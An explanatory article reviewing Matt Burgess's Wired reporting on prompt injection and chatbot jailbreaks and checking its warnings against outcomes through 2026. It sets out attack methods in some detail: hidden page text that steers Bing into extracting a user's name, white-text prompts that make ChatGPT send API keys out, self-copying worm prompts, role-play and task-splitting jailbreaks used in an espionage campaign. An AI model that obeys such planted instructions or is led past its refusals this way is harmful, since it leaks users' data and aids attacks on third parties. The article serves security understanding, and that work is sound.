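# Matt Burgess's Wired reporting on prompt injection and chatbot jailbreaks, 2023–2025, and what happened next

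## What did Burgess report, and whose predictions were they?

Matt Burgess is a British journalist and a senior writer at the technology magazine Wired. Between 2023 and 2025 he wrote a series of articles on ways to attack or misuse chatbots and the large language models (LLMs) behind them. An LLM is a program trained on text to respond to written input with text. Some of the articles covered chatbots that followed instructions hidden in web pages, and others covered users who got chatbots to break their own rules. He also investigated fraud and sexual deepfakes. A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording that AI has made or altered to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Many of the articles included warnings about what would come next, mostly from the researchers he interviewed.

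Burgess moved to Wired's security desk in October 2021. Ahmed (2021), in *Burgess to become Wired senior writer*, gave his beat as data, privacy, surveillance and regulation, and the Pulitzer Center's page *Matt Burgess* adds information security. Earlier that year, while deputy digital editor of Wired's British edition, he published a short introductory book. The publisher's description of Burgess (2021), *Artificial Intelligence (WIRED guides)*, lists machine learning's "susceptibility to hacking" among AI's darker sides. The book came out more than a year before ChatGPT, but a line of jacket copy isn't really a forecast.

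These are his main articles on attacks against chatbots, as other writers describe them:

- 13 April 2023, "The Hacking of ChatGPT Is Just Getting Started": a security executive, Alex Polyakov, gets OpenAI's GPT-4 to break its rules within hours.
- 25 May 2023, "The Security Hole at the Heart of ChatGPT and Bing": text hidden in a web page can take over a chatbot that reads it.
- March 2024, "Here Come the AI Worms": researchers build a prompt that makes an AI system copy that same prompt into other AI systems.
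- October 2024, a story on an attack called Imprompter: a disguised prompt makes a chatbot pick out personal details from a conversation and send them to an attacker.
- 2025, a story on a poisoned document: a hidden prompt makes ChatGPT look for the keys to a user's Google Drive.

Some of the bylines are better documented than others. A 2023 forum post by ronjor, *The Security Hole at the Heart of ChatGPT and Bing*, gives Burgess's name and the date for the May 2023 article. The software developer Simon Willison, who has blogged about these attacks since 2022, names Burgess as the writer of the October 2024 article. The April 2023 date comes from Adversa AI, Polyakov's company. Two digests on a site for security researchers, SoS-VO's *The Hacking of ChatGPT Is Just Getting Started* and *Here Come the AI Worms*, credit Wired but name no writer. Futurism's *Poisoned Invite* is a second-hand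 account of the 2025 story.

### Why a chatbot obeys the text it reads

Software built on an LLM mostly works by joining pieces of text. The developer writes a standing instruction, such as "translate the following into French". The program adds whatever the user or a web page supplies, and the model receives it all as one string.

In September 2022 Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to translate a text that contained an instruction to ignore the directions above and write "Haha pwned!!" instead. The model followed that instruction, and did so again after he added a warning that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not listen to them. A day after Goodside's first examples, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a command in SQL,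 a database query language, into a field such as a username box, and the database runs it.

Prompt injection works like SQL injection, but LLMs have no equivalent of the standard fix. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Willison wanted LLMs to have separate slots for instructions and data too, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models of the time. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. An LLM predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Nothing in that process marks which text is a command and which is data, so he thinks developers may never fully stop the attack.

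Developers label text to show whether it comes from the user or from another source, such as a web page. In March 2023, OpenAI hoped that such labels would help to "eventually solve injections". *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how closely models follow them. The researchers trained classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which source the model attributes a passage to. In one conversation, text in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85 percent as its reasoning. The score stayed at 85 percent when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's words.

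Evidence from Ye and colleagues suggests that models do judge the source of text, but they judge it by how the text sounds, which an attacker controls. This refines the common explanation, given by Willison (2025), that LLMs are "incapable of considering the source of the tokens". The team also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent (an LLM that can act through connected tools) to leak data. The success rate rose from 2 percent where the model confused the speakers least to 70 percent where it confused them most.

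Some researchers have tried to build the missing boundary into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a model that represents, from its first layer onward, which tokens it may execute and which it may not. Models with this design separated the two better, even without special safety training. Prompt injection in general was still an "unresolved problem" in June 2026, according to Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that ranks software security risks (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

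### Who attacks, and who suffers

A jailbreak is a prompt that the user writes to make a model break its rules on what it may say or do. Rossi, Michel and colleagues (2024) give an example in *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*. ChatGPT refused to explain how to hot-wire a car, but it began listing the steps when the researchers asked it to play a dead grandmother who used to tell such stories at bedtime. The user is the attacker here and gets what they asked for, so any victim would be someone else, such as the car's owner.

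In prompt injection, an LLM application treats text as an instruction against the wishes of its developer or user. In the indirect form, the instruction is in material the model reads, such as a web page, email or document. The attacker is then an outsider who may never use the chatbot, and the victim is usually the user. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview. The NCSC had given a more harmful example in 2023, which The Record reported, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a payment reference, and the customer's banking assistant reads it and sends the customer's money to the attacker.

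Sources disagree about whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. By his definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, an attack counts as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text to untrusted text. Rossi and colleagues, however, class jailbreaks as "direct" prompt injections. The vendor Pillar Security points out that OWASP and MITRE, which catalogues attack techniques, do the same. This classification has some logic, since both attacks work through crafted input, but it makes incident counts hard to use. A count of "prompt injections" could consist largely of people provoking a chatbot into being rude, which would be of little use in judging whether a stranger can steal from its users.

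### Hidden text on a page: the Bing experiment

Much of the 2023 coverage drew on a demonstration in *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023), which introduced indirect prompt injection under that name in February 2023. The team began with mock targets, building a chat program on OpenAI's models with tools to search, open pages, read and send email and look up contacts. Every tool returned prepared content, and none could reach a real system. After releasing the first version of the paper, the team got access to Bing's chatbot, as Kai Greshake told Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*, and tried the attack on a real product.

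Microsoft's Edge browser could show the chatbot in a sidebar and, if the user allowed it, let the chatbot read the open page. The test went like this:

1. The researchers wrote instructions into the HTML comments of a page on their own machine. Browsers do not display comments, so a visitor would notice nothing, and no member of the public could stumble on the page.
2. One of the team, playing the user, opened the page and started a chat. Bing passed the page's text to the model, hidden comments included.
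3. The hidden text told the model to find out the user's real name and to persuade the user without raising suspicion. It suggested no topics or techniques.
4. The "user" asked about tomorrow's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about plans for the day and about work. On learning that the user was a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under a pen name or their real one.
5. The user gave the name John Smith. The chatbot then offered a link to a secret online community, ending in a personal "code" which was the name spelled backwards, near enough. Anyone who followed the link would have carried the name to the attacker's site.

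The last step is exfiltration, which means sending private data to an attacker. If the user didn't share the data at first, the chatbot could ask again later in the conversation. Hiding a jailbreak prompt in a web page also got around a safeguard, because Bing ended the session when a user typed in such a prompt but accepted it when it came from a page.

Other versions tried to obtain email addresses and card numbers, and in one the chatbot spoke like a pirate. Greshake told Vice that an attacker would not need to own the website and could instead leave a comment on someone else's page. Microsoft replied that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge and that the company was acting to protect customers.

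The experiment showed that a live commercial chatbot would follow a stranger's hidden instructions and improvise in carrying them out. It is weaker evidence of how victims would respond, because a researcher who knew the script played the victim. The team published sample conversations but no success rate, and nobody measured how many real users would have given their name or clicked.

### Others had warned before him

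By the time Burgess's article on ChatGPT and Bing appeared in May 2023, the warning was about a year old. Rossi and colleagues trace it to May 2022, when the AI safety company Preamble reported the flaw privately to OpenAI. Willison (2025) credits a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with coining the term "prompt injection" on 13 May 2022, four months before his own post. Willison's post made the problem public and tied it to real products. Four days later, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he had "no idea how to reliably beat" it.

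The indirect form reached the press quickly too. Willison (2023) linked to the Bing demonstration on 1 March, and Vice covered it the next day. MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster*, published on 3 April, treated jailbreaks and indirect injection as separate problems. In it, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described adding a line of white text to his web page asking Bing to mention cows. An AI later wrote in a biography of him that he had unfortunately won no awards "for his work with cows". Microsoft's head of AI security, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, conceded that there was no silver bullet. The attack, the danger and the lack of a fix had therefore all been reported before Burgess's piece.

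Burgess was sometimes the first to report a finding. The team behind the 2024 worm gave its study exclusively to Wired, according to IT Brew (2024), though Greshake and colleagues had already described a prompt that spreads like a computer worm and had run one on their mock email program. Scholars also drew on his reporting, with Rossi and colleagues citing a 2023 article of his for the risk that hidden text could extract private data from a browser or an email account.

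### Matching a warning with an outcome

Writing "Burgess predicted" therefore risks crediting him with someone else's claim. A fair comparison credits each claim to its source, whether that was Burgess himself, a person he quoted, a research paper or a headline. Headlines need separate treatment because editors often write them and because they can be stronger than the article supports. "Here Come the AI Worms" reads as if the worms had already arrived, but the study it covered took place in test environments, and according to SoS-VO's digest, nobody had yet seen such a worm used outside researchers' tests.

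The precision of a claim matters as well as its date. In the MIT Technology Review piece, Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, expected chatbots with web access to be "pretty much a disaster" for security and privacy, but he gave no deadline and no measure of disaster. He also thought it was only a matter of time before attackers poisoned the data that models learn from, a forecast that can't be proven wrong because it has no deadline. Vague forecasts like these earn less credit when something bad does happen. The narrower claim that no reliable fix existed is much easier to check.

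Outcomes can be placed on a scale of four steps:

1. A proof of concept on a test system. A proof of concept is an attack that researchers carry out to show that it works, without real victims. Greshake's mock email program belongs here.
2. A proof of concept on a live product, such as the Bing test.
3. A malicious attempt found in the wild.
4. An attack with a confirmed victim.

Finding hidden instructions online isn't enough to show that malicious attempts have followed researchers' demonstrations, because plenty of people hide instructions for other reasons. A case counts as malicious only if the intent is clear. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages. Some were attempts to manipulate reputations or disrupt the AI systems that read them. Others were there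 to protect a site's content or detect AI bots, which is closer to defense than attack. Narayanan's cow joke was also an injected instruction on a public page.

The scale ranks evidence rather than damage. In September 2022, days after Willison's post, a recruitment startup released a GPT-3 bot that answered any tweet about remote work. Strangers soon got it to reveal its instructions and to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. On a strict reading, this incident reaches the top step because it involved a real product and a real victim, though the harm was only embarrassment.

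## Did attackers take up prompt injection as the articles warned?

In May and September 2023, Burgess reported claims that indirect prompt injection was among the most worrying ways to abuse an LLM and would be hard to fix. The claim that it would be hard to fix has held up well. How worrying it is remains harder to judge, because researchers carried out most of the attacks he later covered. Their work shows what criminals could do, but not whether they are doing it.

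### From reading a page to searching a user's files

In the 2023 Bing test, the chatbot could only read a web page and talk to the user, so the attack had to persuade the user to give away information. Two years later, ChatGPT could retrieve data itself through Connectors, a feature that let users link it to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. In August 2025, the security company Zenity demonstrated an attack called AgentFlayer, which showed how an outsider could exploit that link.

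According to The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data*, the attacker shares a document containing a prompt in white text at font size 1. When the victim later asks ChatGPT for something ordinary, such as a summary of a recent meeting, ChatGPT comes across the document in the victim's Drive and follows the hidden prompt instead. It searches for API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to online services, and sends them to an outside server by including them in a web address.

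The victim doesn't have to open the document but does have to ask ChatGPT a question. The attack could extract only small amounts of data, but a key is short enough to steal this way. OpenAI quickly patched the flaw that Zenity had demonstrated, but the general method remained possible. AgentFlayer worked on a live product but had no real victim, so it belongs on the second step of the four-step scale.

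Imprompter, which Burgess had covered in October 2024, targeted personal details in the conversation rather than stored files. In August 2025 another team put instructions in a calendar invitation, where they could stay inactive until a later message from the user of Google's Gemini assistant triggered them. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists the effects as surveillance of the user and control of smart-home devices.

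Attacks like these grew more elaborate over time. Brodt and colleagues examined 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and counted how many of seven stages each attack covered, such as getting the prompt in, surviving into later sessions and spreading to other systems. The attacks of 2023 covered two or three stages, and later ones routinely covered four or more. (The AgentFlayer on their list is a different demonstration, against the coding tool Cursor.) Most of the entries are research, however, so the trend reflects researchers' skill more than criminals' habits.

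### The one forecast with a date

Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Ron Bitton, whose study Burgess covered in "Here Come the AI Worms", thought AI worms could appear in the wild within two to three years, according to The Decoder's *Researchers develop generative AI worm that can steal data*. Counting from March 2024, that means between March 2026 and March 2027.

The researchers named Morris II after a worm that spread in 1988 to about 6,000 of 60,000 networked devices, by IT Brew's figures. Morris II is a text prompt, which they tested on email assistants that used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). These assistants store incoming mail, look up old messages relevant to the current task and add them to the model's input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) divides the prompt into three parts: a jailbreak, an instruction to repeat the prompt in the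 output, and a payload such as data theft.

The attacker emails the prompt to a first victim, whose assistant stores the email. When the assistant later retrieves that email while drafting a reply, it copies the prompt into the reply, along with private details from other emails. The recipient's assistant stores the reply, and the cycle repeats. In a second version, the prompt is inside an image and makes the assistant forward it, which could be used to send spam or propaganda.

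The tests used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. In one set-up, roughly one in five generated messages infected a new assistant. The team called the attack "zero-click", meaning that nobody has to open an attachment or follow a link, but the assistant must still store, retrieve and act on a stranger's mail automatically.

In *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, Bruce Schneier called the worm a natural extension of prompt injection, but "still neat to see". James McQuiggan of the security company KnowBe4 went much further than the study, telling IT Brew that if researchers had a proof of concept, "the cybercriminals are already doing it", though he gave no example.

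The forecast comes true only if someone other than a researcher uses such a prompt. Researchers produced several more of them in 2026. In July, Willison (2026) described one that Håkon Måløy had found in Copilot for Word, Microsoft's AI writing assistant. The attacker hides instructions in a document that someone later uses as source material. Copilot may obey them, alter the new draft and copy the instructions into it. The new draft can then infect other documents without the original. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix, but there was still no defence against the full class of attack. Morris II had worked on assistants in a test environment, whereas Måløy's attack worked on a commercial product, which moves the AI worm from the first step of the scale to the second.

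OpenAI found self-copying prompts while attacking its own models. It had trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections, and in June 2026 it added the requirement that the injection make the target repeat it somewhere public. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a second-hand account in Chinese, gives a mild example. A user asks an assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer's office and book a session. The email contains a hidden request to reply only in Spanish and to quote the whole email at the end, supposedly so that a scheduling system can index it. The assistant complies, and its reply carries the same request to the next reader. In a more harmful case, a fake system warning in a dataset got the model to delete the report it had been asked to write and to copy the attack into a file.

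OpenAI had no evidence of such prompts in any real incident or outside its training environments. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, also reports no effect beyond simulated tools, so these cases remain at the first step. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) also belongs at that step because its experiments took place in controlled research environments.

On this evidence, the forecast had not come true by early December 2026, but it had more than three months left to run. The authors were right that the technique would carry over to real products, but the evidence doesn't show any attacker using it. One possible reason is that a worm needs a chain of people whose assistants all reuse incoming text automatically, while a thief with one good target can send a single poisoned document.

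### A worm that breaks into computers

In June 2026 a University of Toronto team announced that it had built a worm that uses an LLM to break into machines (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). The LLM plans and writes the attacks, whereas in Morris II the attacker infects the LLM. The team treats the two kinds of worm as separate lines of work.

A conventional worm carries a fixed set of break-in methods, so patching the flaws it relies on stops it. The Toronto worm instead examines each machine, guesses its weaknesses, tries an attack and revises the plan if the attack fails. It runs on an open-weight model from 2025 that anyone can download and that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU). Infected machines without a GPU send their queries to infected machines with one. Because no AI company hosts the model, none could cut off the worm's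 access to it.

The team released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that simulated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took administrator control of 23.1 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. It was slow, taking about five days to reach half the network. Only 44 percent of its break-in attempts succeeded, mostly because the model wrote faulty attack code, but other copies kept retrying the same machines. The worm could also use public advisories to exploit flaws disclosed after the model's training had ended, gaining full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

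Two of the headline claims about the worm need adjusting. Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, wrote that it broke into nearly three-quarters of the machines, which matches the study's figure of 73.8 percent of the network. But 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70 percent, and the 73.8 percent comes from dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 vulnerabilities. The study also describes the worm as running on stolen computing power, but in the main experiments the model ran on a shared pool of the researchers' GPUs. In a separate test with GPUs attached to the target machines, the worm installed the model and launched a copy of itself in 69 percent of 32 attempts.

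Sceptics mostly objected to how easy the targets were. Guan and colleagues had put at least one exploitable flaw on every machine, installed no antivirus software or active firewall, and let every machine reach every other. Michael Agee of Trinity Washington University, quoted in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (2026), called the work "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment". He thought even basic monitoring could flag some of the worm's activity. Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University told Live Science that the claim that the worm could target almost any device was "technically correct and emotionally misleading", because the same has been true of malicious code for decades.

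Jamieson O'Reilly, who runs a company that tests clients' security by attacking them, told Goldman that the worm would have to move large model files around a network, which defenders could notice. He expected the defenders' advantage to shrink as models get smaller. Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning was more alarmed, because a generic, freely available model had been enough to run the worm. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only whether the agent could reason its way into vulnerable machines, and they leave open how it would fare against a defended network.

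Neither the Toronto worm nor a later one from Anthropic counts towards the Morris II forecast. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) describes Anthropic's October 2026 report of a program that split itself among 15 Android TV boxes and drew a little computing power from each. Anthropic thought such worms were "months away" from being a real threat. Mousicos also calls these AI worms, so a headline announcing the first AI worm in the wild before March 2027 would count towards the forecast only if the worm were of the Morris II kind.

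### What turned up in the wild

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, catalogues hidden prompts on live web pages. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. The team identified 22 techniques for hiding or wording the prompts, including text at size zero and Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones.

One page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments. The scammers had put instructions in its code telling any AI system that reviewed the advert to approve it. They tried this in 24 different ways and labelled some of them. Unit 42 had first reported the case in December 2025 and believed it was the first of its kind. It knew of no confirmed success against an ad checker in use, so the case counts as a malicious attempt in the wild, the third step of the scale.

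Other pages told AI agents to delete a database or sign the user up for a paid plan. Unit 42 graded severity by what the attacker wanted because it had little evidence of which attacks worked, so a "critical" rating doesn't mean that an attack succeeded.

SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* reports that Google researchers tried to measure the trend by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known injection patterns. They used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives, and found that malicious attempts rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. SecurityWeek gives no count, so the rise may have started from a small number. Many of the prompts were harmless, such as one asking AI assistants to tweet like a bird. The malicious ones told the AI to email login details to the attacker or to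 delete the user's files, though the researchers thought the deletions unlikely to work.

They also saw no significant use of the exfiltration prompts that security researchers had published in 2025, even though those methods worked. This is the best evidence on whether attackers took up what Burgess described, but the scan covered only an archive of public web pages. It would have missed AgentFlayer, which travels in a shared document, and Morris II, which travels in an email.

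Instructions can also come from a supplier that the user trusts. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer on the Chinese forum V2EX found in December 2026 that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning errors that instructed his AI agent to send back the computer's login name, its public internet address, the location of the project's code and the agent's own operating instructions. None of this information was related to his queries.

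Alibaba Cloud said that a high rate of requests had triggered a countermeasure against abuse, and that it would stop sending countermeasures as prompts. But the developer could trigger the response with a single request, as long as it carried the tool's exact identifier. Another forum user could not reproduce it. The developer sent nothing back, and there is no evidence that any agent sent anything. The injection was real and in commercial use, so the case would belong on the third step if the intent was malicious, but Alibaba Cloud's explanation leaves the intent in dispute.

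Brodt and colleagues cite a November 2024 attack with a confirmed loss, in which someone posing as an administrator persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000. They call it the first real-world financial impact of such attacks. But Freysa was a public contest in which players competed to talk the agent into releasing a prize, and the winner typed the prompt directly. The case reaches the fourth step only on a generous reading, and it isn't evidence that a stranger can rob a user through hidden text.

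### What developers now expect of a fix

OpenAI initially hoped that labelling text would solve the problem, but in November 2025 it described resistance to prompt injection as a "hard, open problem". Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that the company conceded a month later that some attacks on AI browsers would probably persist. Atlas includes an agent that clicks and types on the user's behalf, so a successful injection can make it take actions as well as change an answer. OpenAI was still "optimistic" about reducing the risk over time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

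OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a plan to use AI to find attacks before criminals do and then patch the vulnerabilities. GPT-Red is the strongest version of this approach so far. It found a successful attack in 84 percent of test scenarios, against 13 percent for human testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. In one test, it took over an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, changed the prices and cancelled other customers' orders.

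Training against GPT-Red has helped. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since replaced, failed six times less often on its hardest test of direct injection, where the user types the attack. By August GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded about 0.05 percent of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The rate was 3.77 percent for indirect injection, the kind Burgess had warned about.

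These success rates come from OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the odds of a real breach. Still, an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt had an independent 3.77 percent chance of working, the odds that at least one of 18 would work would be roughly even.

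## Did jailbreaks remain possible, and did they lead to real harm?

The earliest of the main articles, "The Hacking of ChatGPT Is Just Getting Started" (April 2023), was mostly about jailbreaks, which users write themselves. According to SoS-VO, Alex Polyakov soon got GPT-4 to write phishing emails and support violence. He also built a "universal" jailbreak that worked on GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. PC Gamer's *It's surprisingly easy to trick an AI chatbot* describes it as a long-winded prompt, which Polyakov's company, Adversa AI, demonstrated by asking how to hot-wire a car.

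Security researchers warned in the article that the rush to release such systems would make it easier for criminals to steal data and cause havoc. Polyakov's company, Adversa AI, sells AI security, so he stood to gain from the alarm. That is a reason to be cautious about the forecast, but it doesn't undermine the demonstration.

People without a commercial interest were saying similar things. In *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, Metz (2023) profiled Alex Albert, a student who ran a website where visitors shared and voted on jailbreaks. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology told Metz to expect "sort of a race", in which updates would stop some jailbreaks and people would find new ones. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society saw mostly "playful hacker behavior" that could become less playful.

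The warning therefore contains two claims: that jailbreaks would keep working, and that they would move from pranks to crime.

### Would jailbreaks keep working?

In July 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere showed that a program could write jailbreaks. It searched for strings of characters that, when added to a forbidden request, made a chatbot answer. Will Knight, not Burgess, wrote Wired's story on this research. The New York Times (2023) quoted a specialist who called the paper "a game changer" that could make the industry rethink its guardrails.

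In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1, a prominent model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They used 50 prompts chosen at random from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. R1 failed to block any of them, according to the study, which Wired covered.

R1 resisted jailbreaks poorly, and models now vary widely in how well they resist them. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 on resistance to three kinds of jailbreak. R1 scored 52 overall, against 98 for Claude 4.5 and 99 for one of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. Most models did worst against PAIR, in which a second AI rewrites the prompt after each refusal. Grok 4.1 scored 99 against one set of ready-made jailbreaks but 38 against PAIR. A model can therefore do well on a test that uses a fixed list of prompts and still be jailbroken by someone who keeps trying.

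The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a red team that attacks AI systems to test them, and by December 2025 it had broken every system it had tried. AISI also measures how long experts need to jailbreak a model, and it found a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, attributed the improvement to engineering work on safeguards, because a model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it resisted attacks.

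The times that AISI reported in 2026 were still mostly in hours:

- **GPT-5.5:** The team took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version.
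- **GPT-5.6:** AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's own documentation. OpenAI says it blocked the specific attacks.
- **Claude Fable 5:** Within a few hours the team had a jailbreak that produced harmful answers to single questions. After two more days it sometimes worked on tasks in which the model used tools, as Davies wrote in a post quoted in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

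Polyakov also needed only a couple of hours in 2023, but the comparison is misleading because AISI's red team jailbreaks models professionally and has its own software. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team sending thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot until it gave a recipe for a lethal mixture. In February 2026 AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems. Attackers have improved along with the defences, which may be why the time needed to jailbreak a model has not kept rising.

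Some models now cost a less skilled attacker far more to jailbreak than others. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimated these costs in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and wrote software to recombine them. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using this method would need to spend more than $14,000.

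Some parts of the jailbreaks came from public forums and took about fifteen minutes to find. When an expert steered the search by hand, the number of universal jailbreaks rose to 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI succeeded in jailbreaking GPT-5.6. These results are compatible because FAR.AI recombined known tricks, whereas AISI's experts could invent new ones. But a criminal can choose Grok instead, so the safeguards on the best-protected models protect the public less than their scores suggest.

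OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports the biggest recent gain in resistance to jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the most severe biological requests, Astra refused 98.2 percent and Sol 10.3 percent. These gaps overstate Astra's improvement, because OpenAI had used other AI models to write prompts that specifically beat its older models. The tests also left out the filters that protect the public version, so the figures don't measure how often that version would fail.

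Four outside companies then attacked Astra with its filters on and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write attack code, and the company added protections against them. OpenAI's testers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' rules, which an ordinary attacker can't. One part of this effort took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI still calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models", so the first claim has held up, although breaking the best models now takes far more work than one person can do in an afternoon.

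### Did they move from pranks to crime?

Criminals were interested in unrestricted chatbots before the April 2023 article came out. Adversa AI's *ChatGPT digest* from February 2023 summarises a report of sellers on the messaging app Telegram who charged $5.50 per 100 queries for unrestricted access to OpenAI's model. The sellers got round ChatGPT's restrictions by connecting to the model through the interface meant for software developers, so they didn't need a clever prompt.

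In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a much more serious case, an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

The hackers jailbroke Claude by telling it that it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the work, including looking for weaknesses, writing attack code and sorting stolen data. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work.

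The jailbreak let the hackers use Claude to work quickly and without breaks, but they chose the targets, built the system that directed it and approved the main decisions. They might have managed some of the break-ins without Claude, though probably not so many attempts at once with so few people. This account is Anthropic's own, but the company could see the conversations and had little to gain from admitting that its safeguards had failed. On the four-step scale, this is an attack with confirmed victims.

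The researchers had warned of data theft in 2023. The hackers used Claude to steal data, though from organisations that may never have used the chatbot themselves. Splitting an attack into small requests is hard to stop because no single request breaks a rule. OpenAI now lists this among the threats it plans for, noting that a user can spread permissible steps across several sessions and accounts.

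Not all crimes involving AI involve jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* mentions that people have already used models to help plan terrorist attacks and design explosives, but it doesn't separate cases where someone defeated a safeguard from cases where the model just answered. Counting every such crime as a jailbreak would make the 2023 warning look more accurate than it was. The espionage campaign is stronger evidence that jailbreaks led to harm, because Anthropic explained how the hackers got past the model's refusals.

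### When is it a jailbreak? The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026 the US government in effect took a commercial AI model off the market because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to a small group of approved partners.

Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). That evening the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched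 off both models for everyone.

Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's paper, described the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable some code with publicly known flaws and some in which they had planted new ones. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but it fixed the code when they asked it to do that instead. The researchers then manually turned its output, in several steps, into scripts for testing the repairs.

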